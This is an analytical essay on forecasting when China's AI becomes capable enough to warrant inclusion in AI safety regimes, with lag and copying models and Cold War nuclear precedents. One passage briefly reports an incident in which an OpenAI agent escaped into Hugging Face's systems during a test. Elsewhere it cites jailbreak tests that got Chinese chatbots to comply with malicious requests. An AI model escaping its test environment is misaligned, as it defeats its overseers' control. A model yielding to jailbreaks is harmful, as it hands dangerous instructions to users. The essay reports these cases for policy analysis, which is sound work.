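# Forecasting when an excluded AI power becomes too capable to leave out of governance

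## Who is left out of AI safety agreements, and the terms a forecaster needs

AI safety agreements are arrangements in which governments, often together with companies, try to reduce the dangers of the most advanced AI, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons, and a loss of human control over AI systems. Governments began making such agreements in large groups in 2023, and the results so far are loose. Ministers sign declarations, testing bodies compare methods, and companies promise to warn others about accidents. None of the agreements between large groups of states provides for inspections. "Safety regime" here means any standing arrangement between states to reduce AI risk, from a warning channel to a treaty with inspections.

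An excluded power is a state that builds advanced AI and has no seat in a given safety regime. China is the most important case. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is roughly 75% and the Chinese share roughly 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

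Governments and researchers disagree about whether a state like China should be included in AI safety agreements from the start, stay outside, or be invited to join once its AI is capable enough. Anyone who takes the last view has to decide which indicators to use as a trigger, a measurable condition set in advance that prompts the invitation. They also have to judge how far to trust forecasts of Chinese AI, because negotiations take time and would have to start before the condition is met.

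### The main regimes and who sits in them

China took part in the first international summit on AI safety, which the British government opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration along with the European Union. The signatories recorded a shared understanding of the risks of advanced AI and a need to work together on them. They founded no organisation, but agreed who would host the next summits.

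The first body to do regular technical work left China out. After Bletchley, several governments set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. In November 2024, a group of these institutes formed an international network. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, lists the network's ten current members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India also has an institute but is not a member.

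After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remains a member through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which hosted the San Diego meeting according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). The members finished their first joint guidance in Seoul in July 2026, covering how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and get the best performance from a model. These governments are agreeing on how to measure AI without China, so a forecaster who relies on official measurements of Chinese models will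 mostly be relying on China's competitors.

The Group of Seven rich democracies, which has never included China, began its own effort, the Hiroshima process, in 2023. Under it, AI companies report voluntarily on how they manage risk. Tanner and colleagues note that ministers updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but that the leaders left the process out of their texts at the Évian summit in June. France, as host, brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions and invited the heads of AI companies to the leaders' lunch. The G7 can evidently include outsiders when it wants to, but it did not include China.

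Only the United Nations includes every state in its AI talks. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with all 193 member states. A panel of 40 scientists reported to it on the evidence but declined to recommend any policy. Universal membership has made the Dialogue somewhat less focused. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser gave a speech. The mandate currently covers one more session, in New York in May 2027.

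Two declarations followed in the autumn of 2026, and neither the United States nor China has signed either. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September, according to the list the President of Finland published with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The leaders want mandatory testing before companies deploy a model. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That roughly describes a trigger, though the leaders named no threshold.

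President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and shared warnings of serious incidents. The developers that signed also promise mechanisms to shut down their own models. The agreement sets no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

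The list of governments named in the Paris Call grew within a day, so anyone citing it should check the list's date. The Canadian Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the areas that need urgent results.

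| Regime or declaration | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | signed | signed |
| G7 Hiroshima process | from 2023 | member | outside |
| Network of testing institutes (now NAAIMES) | November 2024 | member | outside |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | declined | signed |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | takes part | takes part |
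| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | outside | founder and host |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | not signed | not signed |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | not signed | not signed |

### Exclusion comes in degrees

In half of those rows China and the United States have the same status, and in two others China takes part but the United States does not. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, about 60 states and territories signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, while the United States and Britain refused. DW (2025) reported that the US Vice President, JD Vance, had warned the summit against "excessive regulation".

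A forecaster therefore can't answer a question like "Will China be inside AI safety governance by 2028?" without first specifying the regime. China is already in the UN dialogue but not in the network of testing institutes, and neither China nor the United States is in the Paris Call.

A forecast also depends on why a country is absent. The Call for Control and the Paris Call remain open to new signatures, so China could join either by signing, and a new invitation would change little. Here a forecaster needs to predict only Beijing's choice. The institutes' network and the G7 have fixed memberships, so a forecaster has to predict whether the members would admit China and then whether Beijing would join.

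A state can also be partly inside a regime. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although their government did not, which gives the regime some influence over American AI. No Chinese company appears on either version of the list. The weakest form of involvement is contact outside any regime. In October 2026, for example, a delegation from Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief its staff (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). The American and Chinese governments also held direct talks on AI during 2026.

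Membership of American-led and Chinese-led groups also overlaps. Kazakhstan signed the Call for Control, is a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation described below, and in June 2026 joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on securing supplies of chips and minerals. Washington may want to end such overlap. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter that warns 35 partner countries against "duplicative initiatives". The draft did not name China or its organisation, and it had not been sent as of mid-August.

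### The bodies China has built

China's approximate counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. The fullest account of it, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It describes CnAISDA as a coalition of existing organisations, centred on Tsinghua University, that mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They claim government support, and Singer and colleagues find the claim credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

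CnAISDA did not itself test models when Singer and colleagues wrote, but some of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Their tests included checks on whether a model could advise a user on making dangerous chemicals. Outsiders sometimes found it hard to judge the quality of these tests. A regime that wanted to admit China would therefore have a body to invite, and its people appear to worry about catastrophic risk. But the American and British institutes bring test results produced under a government mandate, and in mid-2025 CnAISDA had nothing equivalent. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backs the association largely to gain a part in global discussions.

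The second body is bigger and has less to do with safety. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered there, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Its stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". By August it had 38 members. China was the first member to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), from EconoTimes, described WAICO's planned work as practical partnerships and capacity building in the Global South.

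Speakers at a discussion Tanner and colleagues convened in July called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments, and pointed out that no Western country had joined. The forum was largely Western and met only a week after the signing, and WAICO may still develop a safety function. For now, WAICO is better evidence that China wants to host rules on AI than that it will accept limits on its own developers.

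### The terms

The frontier consists of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Companies use models internally before they release them, so the frontier is usually ahead of anything an outsider can test. The public frontier consists of the most capable released models.

Testers use benchmarks to compare a model with the frontier. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as 500 programming problems, and a model's score is usually the share it solves. Scores mislead once the tasks have leaked into models' training data, so some testers use held-out benchmarks, whose tasks they keep private.

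Most of the leading American models run on their owners' computers, and users send them requests. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download, run and change it. Nobody can recall the model afterwards, and users can strip out its safeguards, a risk that the developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledge. Such models contribute a good deal to China's influence abroad. ChinaTechNews staff cite figures from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, that put downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family above three billion in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma during 2026. Downloads are a crude measure, since one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The downloads also mean that a regime that leaves China out still has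 Chinese models running inside its members' borders.

Compute is computing power, and people count it in two ways. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make one model. Compute stock is the total AI computing power a country or company has. Analysts usually state it in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. If a chip does half as much arithmetic per second as an H100, 10,000 of them count as 5,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data with one another.

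Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022 to hold down China's compute stock. This complicates forecasting, because predicting Chinese models three years out also requires predicting American trade policy.

Lag is the number of months a follower takes to reach a capability level after the leader does. If an American model first scores 60% on a benchmark in January and a Chinese model does so in August, the lag at that level is seven months. Forecasters can't measure the lag until the follower reaches that level. If no Chinese model had reached 60% by December, they would know only that the lag was at least eleven months.

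The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in ability. The UN panel estimated that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles every four to seven months. A country eight months behind would have a little under half the leader's capacity at the slower rate and a quarter at the faster rate. A trigger set at eight months could therefore go off at quite different gaps in ability, depending on how fast the field was moving.

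## Define what "too capable to leave out" means

A country can be too capable to leave out of a safety regime for three reasons: it can undo what the regime achieves, it can cause the harm the regime is meant to prevent on its own, or the members cannot check and enforce their rules without it. Each reason gives a separate test that requires a different measurement, and a country can meet one test while falling short of another. A forecaster therefore has to choose a test before attaching a date or probability to the event.

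### Three tests

Under the head-start test, an outsider is too capable once it can undo the regime's benefit. Many safety measures work by giving people time to prepare. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skill, to selected partners so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Firefox browser's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. This head start ends once anyone outside the arrangement has an equivalent model, so the forecaster has to compare how far behind the rival is with how long the safety measure takes. Inviting the rival helps if it would then hold back its own model until the repairs are complete.

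Under the harm test, an outsider is too capable once its own models could cause the disaster that the regime exists to prevent. For example, if the fear is a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a company outside the regime could make the damage possible by releasing one such model with open weights, however far ahead the American models are. The outsider's lag affects only when it reaches the dangerous level, so a country twelve months behind gets there twelve months after the leader. The forecaster needs a fixed danger level and an estimate of how well the outsider's developers guard their models. Inviting the outsider into the regime helps if its developers then adopt better safeguards.

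Under the verification test, an outsider is too capable to leave out once the members cannot check or enforce their own rules without it. Whether a country meets the test depends almost entirely on what the rules are. The network of testing institutes can agree on how to run a benchmark without China, but enforcing a ban on training very large models requires somebody to count the chips in Chinese data centres. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), accordingly makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council and supports each country's independent efforts to check the other. China already meets the test for a treaty of that kind, more because of its chips and territory than the quality of its models. A country with mediocre models and a huge compute stock would meet it too.

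### Lead time against lag

The head-start test compares two numbers. T is the lead time, the number of months a safety measure needs before rivals reach the same capability, and L is the rival's lag in months. Leaving the rival out is safe only while L is at least T.

If a programme needs six months to repair the software of hospitals and banks (T = 6) and the rival trails by eight months, the defenders finish with two months to spare. If the rival trails by four months, it has an equally strong hacking model when the repairs are about two-thirds complete, and the remaining systems are exposed during the last two months. The finished repairs are still useful, but other measures would be nearly worthless by then. For example, a government that keeps a dangerous technique secret while it prepares defences gains little from the secrecy once a rival has published the technique.

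A lag of eight months is enough for this programme but far too short for one that needs two years. The lag at which China becomes too capable to leave out therefore depends on the measure used, and a forecaster who quotes a single lag is assuming a particular measure, whether or not they name it.

The time defenders have also depends on when they start, which can be before a model's release. Suppose the public lag is four months, but the leader's partners get the model two months before its release. They then have six months until the rival's release, which is just enough. If the rival's government uses its own model privately for a month before releasing it, the partners have only five. Such secrecy also makes restraint harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of two competing developers and finds that slowing down together is harder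 to sustain when each can hide its newest capabilities for a while, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. The developers in the model are companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

A safety regime can also shorten the lag it depends on. Suppose a new rule requires American companies to test each model for three months before release, and defenders get each model only on release. If Chinese developers carry on as before, a public lag of eight months falls to five, which is less than the six the defenders need. If Chinese developers depend on copying released American models, the delay slows them too, and the lag may barely change.

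A forecaster will usually have a range for L, perhaps four to eight months, which includes values on both sides of T = 6. Whoever writes the trigger decides how likely a shortfall has to be before it prompts an invitation.

### When the leader pauses

Some proposals go beyond a head start and would have the leader slow down or stop. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AIs above a given capability level. A pause is the extreme case. If the rival does all its own research, the leader's pause doesn't slow it, and the rival catches up after about L months. With a lag of eight months, the leader can pause for about eight months before it has to restart or accept second place.

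A rival that copies, by contrast, has nothing new to copy once the leader stops. Copying here covers more than distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip between researchers, staff changing companies, and reconstructing methods from public information. It adds that news of a breakthrough can prompt other companies to try the same thing.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) puts this into a formula. Each month the follower gains a fixed amount from its own research and closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap by copying. Suppose it trails by 100 units of capability and gains about 17 units a month, so its lag is six months, and four-fifths of that gain comes from copying. When the leader stops, the follower at first gains about 13 units a month from copying and 3 from its own research. Once it has closed half the gap, copying adds only about 7 units a month, and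 near the end almost nothing. The follower therefore needs about twelve months to catch up, instead of the six it would have needed at its original speed.

If s is the share of the follower's progress that came from copying just before the pause, the catch-up time C is

C = L × (−ln(1 − s)) / s,

where ln is the natural logarithm. As s approaches zero, C approaches L, which is the case of the independent rival.

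| Share of progress from copying | Catch-up time if L = 4 months | Catch-up time if L = 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 11.1 months |
| 80% | 8.0 months | 16.1 months |
| 90% | 10.2 months | 20.5 months |

A rival four months behind would spoil a six-month pause unless more than about 58% of its progress came from copying. For a pause, an estimate of the lag is therefore of limited use without an estimate of how much the rival copies.

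The formula holds the follower's own research at a constant speed, which favors the leader. Gan also ran a fuller version in which computing power keeps growing and better models speed up research. In that version, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped if copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress, and 6.0 months if it relies on its own research. If it also has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, because it makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had at the time. If the leader slows down instead of stopping, its lead still shrinks, but the follower never overtakes it as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research alone.

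The 12 months is an assumption, though, and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, then solved for the share of copying that would produce them. The 81% therefore gives no independent support for the 12 months. Whether Chinese developers copy anything like that much is disputed. The commentary *America First* presents what it calls a simplified view, in which American companies advance the frontier while Chinese companies distil their models and follow. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* rejects the claim that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation, and notes that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. But paper counts measure the size of a research community, and are weak evidence of how far its best models depend on American ones.

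Gan's scenario also shows how much can depend on the choice of test. If both countries race, the assumed probability of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, cuts it to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27%, so including the rival adds almost nothing. But this assumes that whichever country first reaches the most advanced AI ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the leader's pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%, because the follower still builds dangerous models of its own. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the 94% falls to 47%. The inputs are illustrative and deliberately grim, but it is plausible that the leader gains more by sharing safety knowledge than by staying ahead when the rival's own models are the danger.

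### The case for inviting the rival early

Many people who want China included think capability is the wrong ground for an invitation. Chinese scholars often argue from shared risk instead. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, argues that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse cross borders, and that governments may mistake a technical failure for a hostile act. The second point is a strong objection to any trigger based on lag, because two nuclear-armed states can misread an AI accident whether one trails by three months or thirty. A warning channel is therefore worth having at any gap.

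Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests starting modestly, with cooperation against misuse by criminals and terrorists and with emergency contact points between government agencies. One example is an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. Xiao concedes that Beijing has called for substantive technical talks but has not publicly set out an agenda for them. Inviting a country early achieves little if it has nothing to propose, though emergency contact points need less of an agenda than most other measures.

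*How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes a narrower case. It defends Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley on the grounds that no government wants a terrorist to be able to make a biological weapon easily, or wants an AI system that deceives its developers. Singer would limit cooperation to areas that give away little, such as emergency planning and research on how to verify safety tests, and would screen technical exchanges in case they improve Chinese AI.

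Some former American officials favour talks for a more self-interested reason. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talks show Washington where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This answers the worry that only the rival learns from contact. But Chu also spoke of learning how to exploit the vulnerabilities, which gives Beijing a reason to stay away.

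Others object on grounds of fairness. Li and Li (2024), in *Can't leave China out of AI*, interpret China's absence from Western-led coalitions as a deliberate choice to keep its distance from rules the West writes, not as indifference to safety. If they are right, inviting China to sign finished rules is likely to fail, however well timed the invitation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) extends the argument to countries with no advanced AI, and cites a survey of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five of the main AI safety declarations. The survey is weak evidence of exclusion, since some countries choose not to sign, as the United States did in Paris in 2025. The draft treaty on superintelligence offers the practical counterargument that an agreement with few parties can respond faster. Fairness is a better guide for a forum that sets general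 norms than for an inspection regime that has to act within weeks.

The last argument for early inclusion is that terms may be easier to agree before the rival reaches parity. Gan gives this some formal support. In a joint pause, each country has to be able to detect a secret advance by the other and respond in time. The less time there is to do this, the more inspection the deal needs, and in Gan's worked example the deal stops being worthwhile once that time falls below 6.9 months. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years. With a six-month lag and a follower that gets 81% of its progress from copying, the deal holds for 18.9 months. It holds for 2.5 months if that share is 41%, and cannot begin if the follower doesn't need to copy at all. The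 payoffs and inspection costs are invented, and halving the cost of inspection would let even near-equals start a pause.

But the weaker country must also want the deal, and a large gap can make it less willing. When Gan assumes that the leader would win 55% of the control at stake in an open race rather than half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and the 18.9 months fall to 10.8. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh analyse, a developer that is behind always races until it catches up, and developers pause together only when they are level. Early inclusion therefore looks more promising for warning channels and incident reports, which require little of the follower, than for limits on development, which would keep it behind.

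### The case for waiting, and for keeping the rival out

Almost everyone in this debate accepts some contact between the U.S. and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold talks by November. Even firm critics of Beijing support some discussion of safety, but they disagree with advocates of early inclusion about timing and what China should receive.

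Advocates of a coalition of democracies want to secure a lead before making agreements with rivals. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation, and that safety talks with China go best when the American advantage is large. It also warns that a close race would push companies to release models without careful testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar order, in which an American-led partnership of allies develops advanced AI while chip restrictions hold China back. Agreements with adversaries come in a fifth phase, to reassure them that nobody is running secret training projects.

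This view is hard to reconcile with a capability trigger. Under a trigger built on the head-start test, the rival is invited when its lag has become too short. If Anthropic is right about bargaining, that is roughly the worst moment to negotiate, and the offer should come while the lead is long. Advocates of a lead therefore have a reason to make the offer early, although they tend to present the lead as something to secure first.

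ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes seven assumptions in the company's paper, beginning with the claim that transformative AI will arrive within two years and that the competition will be decided then. The newsletter notes that Anthropic's chief executive earlier expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, whereas the new paper expects it by 2028. If the decisive period keeps moving, so does the point at which the US lead is secure enough for talks. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would profit from tighter controls on them, which is a reason to check its claims but does not make them false. The measures that protect the lead also strain diplomacy, and Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before they meet.

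Opponents of a fuller role for China object first that a seat gives information to a rival. Singer's answer is to choose topics that reveal little. That seems adequate for emergency planning but much less so for joint testing of advanced models, where the testers learn how the models work.

A seat may also give the rival legitimacy. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, wrote in late 2025 about a new AI safety framework from China's internet regulator. According to an official commentary, one purpose of the framework was to win foreign trust so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. Colville concludes that China has to be included in governance but should not lead it. That distinction is sensible, and excluding China would not deny it much legitimacy, since it now hosts its own organisation with dozens of members.

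Another worry is that wider membership weakens the rules. *America First* makes this point generally, citing the World Trade Organization as an example of dysfunctional multilateral bargaining. But the regimes without China have not produced strict rules either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) blames great-power rivalry for the weak pledges of both the Hiroshima process, which excludes China, and Bletchley, which included it. Such rivalry seems to weaken the rules whoever takes part. Nobody can say how much China's membership would weaken a strict regime, because there is no strict regime to compare.

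The most serious objection is that China's conduct does not match its promises. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. Anthropic also cites a CAISI test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI works for a rival government, but independent researchers found similar weaknesses. Using a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, the China Media Project got DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots to give instructions for making drugs and explosives. Colville argues that local officials in China have long put growth ahead of safety rules, and that Beijing's commitment to open models makes stricter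 controls on them unlikely.

These findings are good evidence against taking a Chinese signature on trust. But under the harm test they are also a reason to bring China in sooner, because poor safeguards make a capable model more dangerous, and excluding its developer does nothing to improve them. The objection therefore applies mainly to the terms on which China joins. A regime could offer a seat on condition that Chinese developers publish their safety tests and let outsiders repeat them, and withdraw the seat if they stopped.

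## Study how earlier agreements dealt with powers left outside

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for an excluded power becoming capable. In the late 1940s American intelligence agencies were forecasting the first Soviet bomb, and in the early 1960s the first Chinese one. Enough of their estimates are now public to score for accuracy. Governments then usually took decades to bring each newcomer into an agreement.

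### Forecasting the Soviet and Chinese bombs

On 1 July 1949, a committee of American intelligence agencies reported that the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable date was mid-1953. State Department official Gordon Arneson wrote in a cover note that "positive reliable intelligence" now supported what had been educated guesses. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August, about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one.

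The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic test got worse as analysts refined it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that in 1946 the agency estimated a range of 1950 to 1953, and that by July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953. The CIA repeated that date five days before the test. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show that it did so again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it.

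Soviet secrecy left the analysts with little direct evidence, so they reasoned from the supply of uranium. They thought the Soviet Union had little good ore and that Western export controls were keeping equipment from the project. For everything else, they relied on the American project's timetable. In early 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported shipments of 30 tons a month of highly purified calcium, which chemists use to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, more than the analysts thought Soviet ore could supply, but they trusted their ore estimates over this evidence. They also believed Soviet spies had learned nothing useful, but by Burr's account, espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two.

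After the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency's forecast had been off by only "a few months", counting from the earliest date it had considered possible. A forecaster who publishes both an earliest and a most probable date can later cite whichever turns out closer, so it is best to decide in advance which date the forecast will be judged by.

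The agencies had much better pictures for the Chinese bomb, but they still misjudged when China would test it. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) concluded on 26 August that the test would probably come after the end of the year, and China tested its bomb 51 days later, on 16 October. Satellite photographs from that August showed a test site at Lop Nur with a 325-foot tower, and the analysts thought the site could be ready in about two months. But the only Chinese production reactor they had found, at Baotou, had probably started in early 1964, or in late 1963 at the earliest, and would need at least 18 months to produce enough plutonium for a testable device, so they put the earliest test date at mid-1965. They admitted that preparing a site without a bomb was "incongruous", and attributed it to uneven progress across the programme.

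China's first nuclear device, tested in October 1964, used enriched uranium, and American analysts had been watching the wrong route to a bomb. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, traces the uranium to a plant at Lanzhou that American intelligence knew about but did not think had been running long enough to produce it. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) had estimated that Lanzhou would not produce weapons-grade uranium before 1965. A 1963 estimate gave late 1964 or beyond as the more likely date for a test, which was more accurate than the forecast made seven weeks before the test.

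Policymakers handled the uncertainty better than the analysts did. In September 1964, the Soviet ambassador told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. The CIA held to its view, but on 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that a test might come soon. The announcement had little downside and kept the test from catching Asian allies unprepared.

### How good the forecasts were in general

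Two famous failures are a poor sample. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* scores 199 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether countries would seek nuclear weapons. Predictions that a country would do so were right 44% of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 84% of the time from 1960 to 1966. The appendix also gives Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Under one way of deciding which countries really sought a bomb, the agencies improved from 0.381, worse than always saying 50%, to 0.147.

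These were mostly forecasts about intentions over ten years, which is easier than giving a date. Assessments with a more specific time frame were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right, after adjusting for the type of country. Another 54 assessments used words like "could" or "might" and were too vague to score.

Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German nuclear estimates from the Cold War, wrote in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, but that since the 1960s underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates. Most of the early errors in the appendix were overestimates, because analysts expected countries such as Sweden and Canada to want weapons that they never built. This suggests that analysts overestimated how many countries would try and underestimated how fast the determined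 ones would go. China is plainly trying to build advanced AI, so underestimating its speed is the more relevant error.

Some American forecasts of China's weapons in the 1960s were too slow and others too fast. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) put a deliverable Chinese hydrogen bomb several years away, but China tested one in June 1967. The same estimate correctly gave China little chance of an intercontinental missile before 1970. A Pentagon office had predicted in October 1964 that China would be able to destroy New York and Washington by 1975, but China did not fly a missile over that kind of range until 1980.

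### From first test to a seat

On 25 July 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded a treaty without China that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Part of the purpose was to put pressure on Beijing. In his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reported using talk of stopping the spread of weapons to "hammer away at China". China responded within a week by demanding the destruction of all nuclear weapons and a conference of all heads of government, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. It tested its first nuclear bomb 15 months after the treaty.

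In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted that a Chinese bomb would increase pressure for the "full acceptance of Communist China" in the world community. That pressure came within weeks of China's 1964 test. Time's *Red China Start of the Chain* reported that the UN Secretary-General had taken up Beijing's call for a summit and that Cambodia had proposed giving Beijing a UN seat. An American official complained that these were "the dividends of being a bastard". By the end of October, the Committee on Nuclear Weapons Capabilities (1964), a US government group, was discussing the "rising problem" of pressure to let China into disarmament talks.

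China did not want a seat at the Geneva disarmament conference when Indonesia's foreign minister, Subandrio, suggested inviting it. Eleven days after China's first nuclear test, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Ambassador Yao, Please Set an Appointment with Subandrio* (1964) replied that China would attend no conference connected with the United Nations until it recovered its rights there, which Taiwan's government then held. The ministry also objected that a few big powers controlled the Geneva talks. A forecaster who correctly predicted the date of the test but assumed that inclusion would soon follow would have been wrong by decades.

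The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, would have let China keep its weapons as a member, because it defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said in 1963 that 95% of the American interest in such a treaty was "because of Communist China", and that the United States probably could not ratify one that China stayed out of. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* dates its entry into force to March 1970, with 46 members. The United States had therefore ratified the treaty without China less than seven years after Rusk sincerely judged China's membership indispensable.

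China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, according to its Foreign Ministry. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, connects the change to China's rising status after the Cold War, when arms control became a way of dealing with the other major powers. Other countries also pressed China to join. The Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* reported that a senior American official had visited Beijing in June 1991 largely to ask for a signature, and Japan asked too. These reasons have little to do with a new Chinese capability, since China had already had the hydrogen bomb for 24 years.

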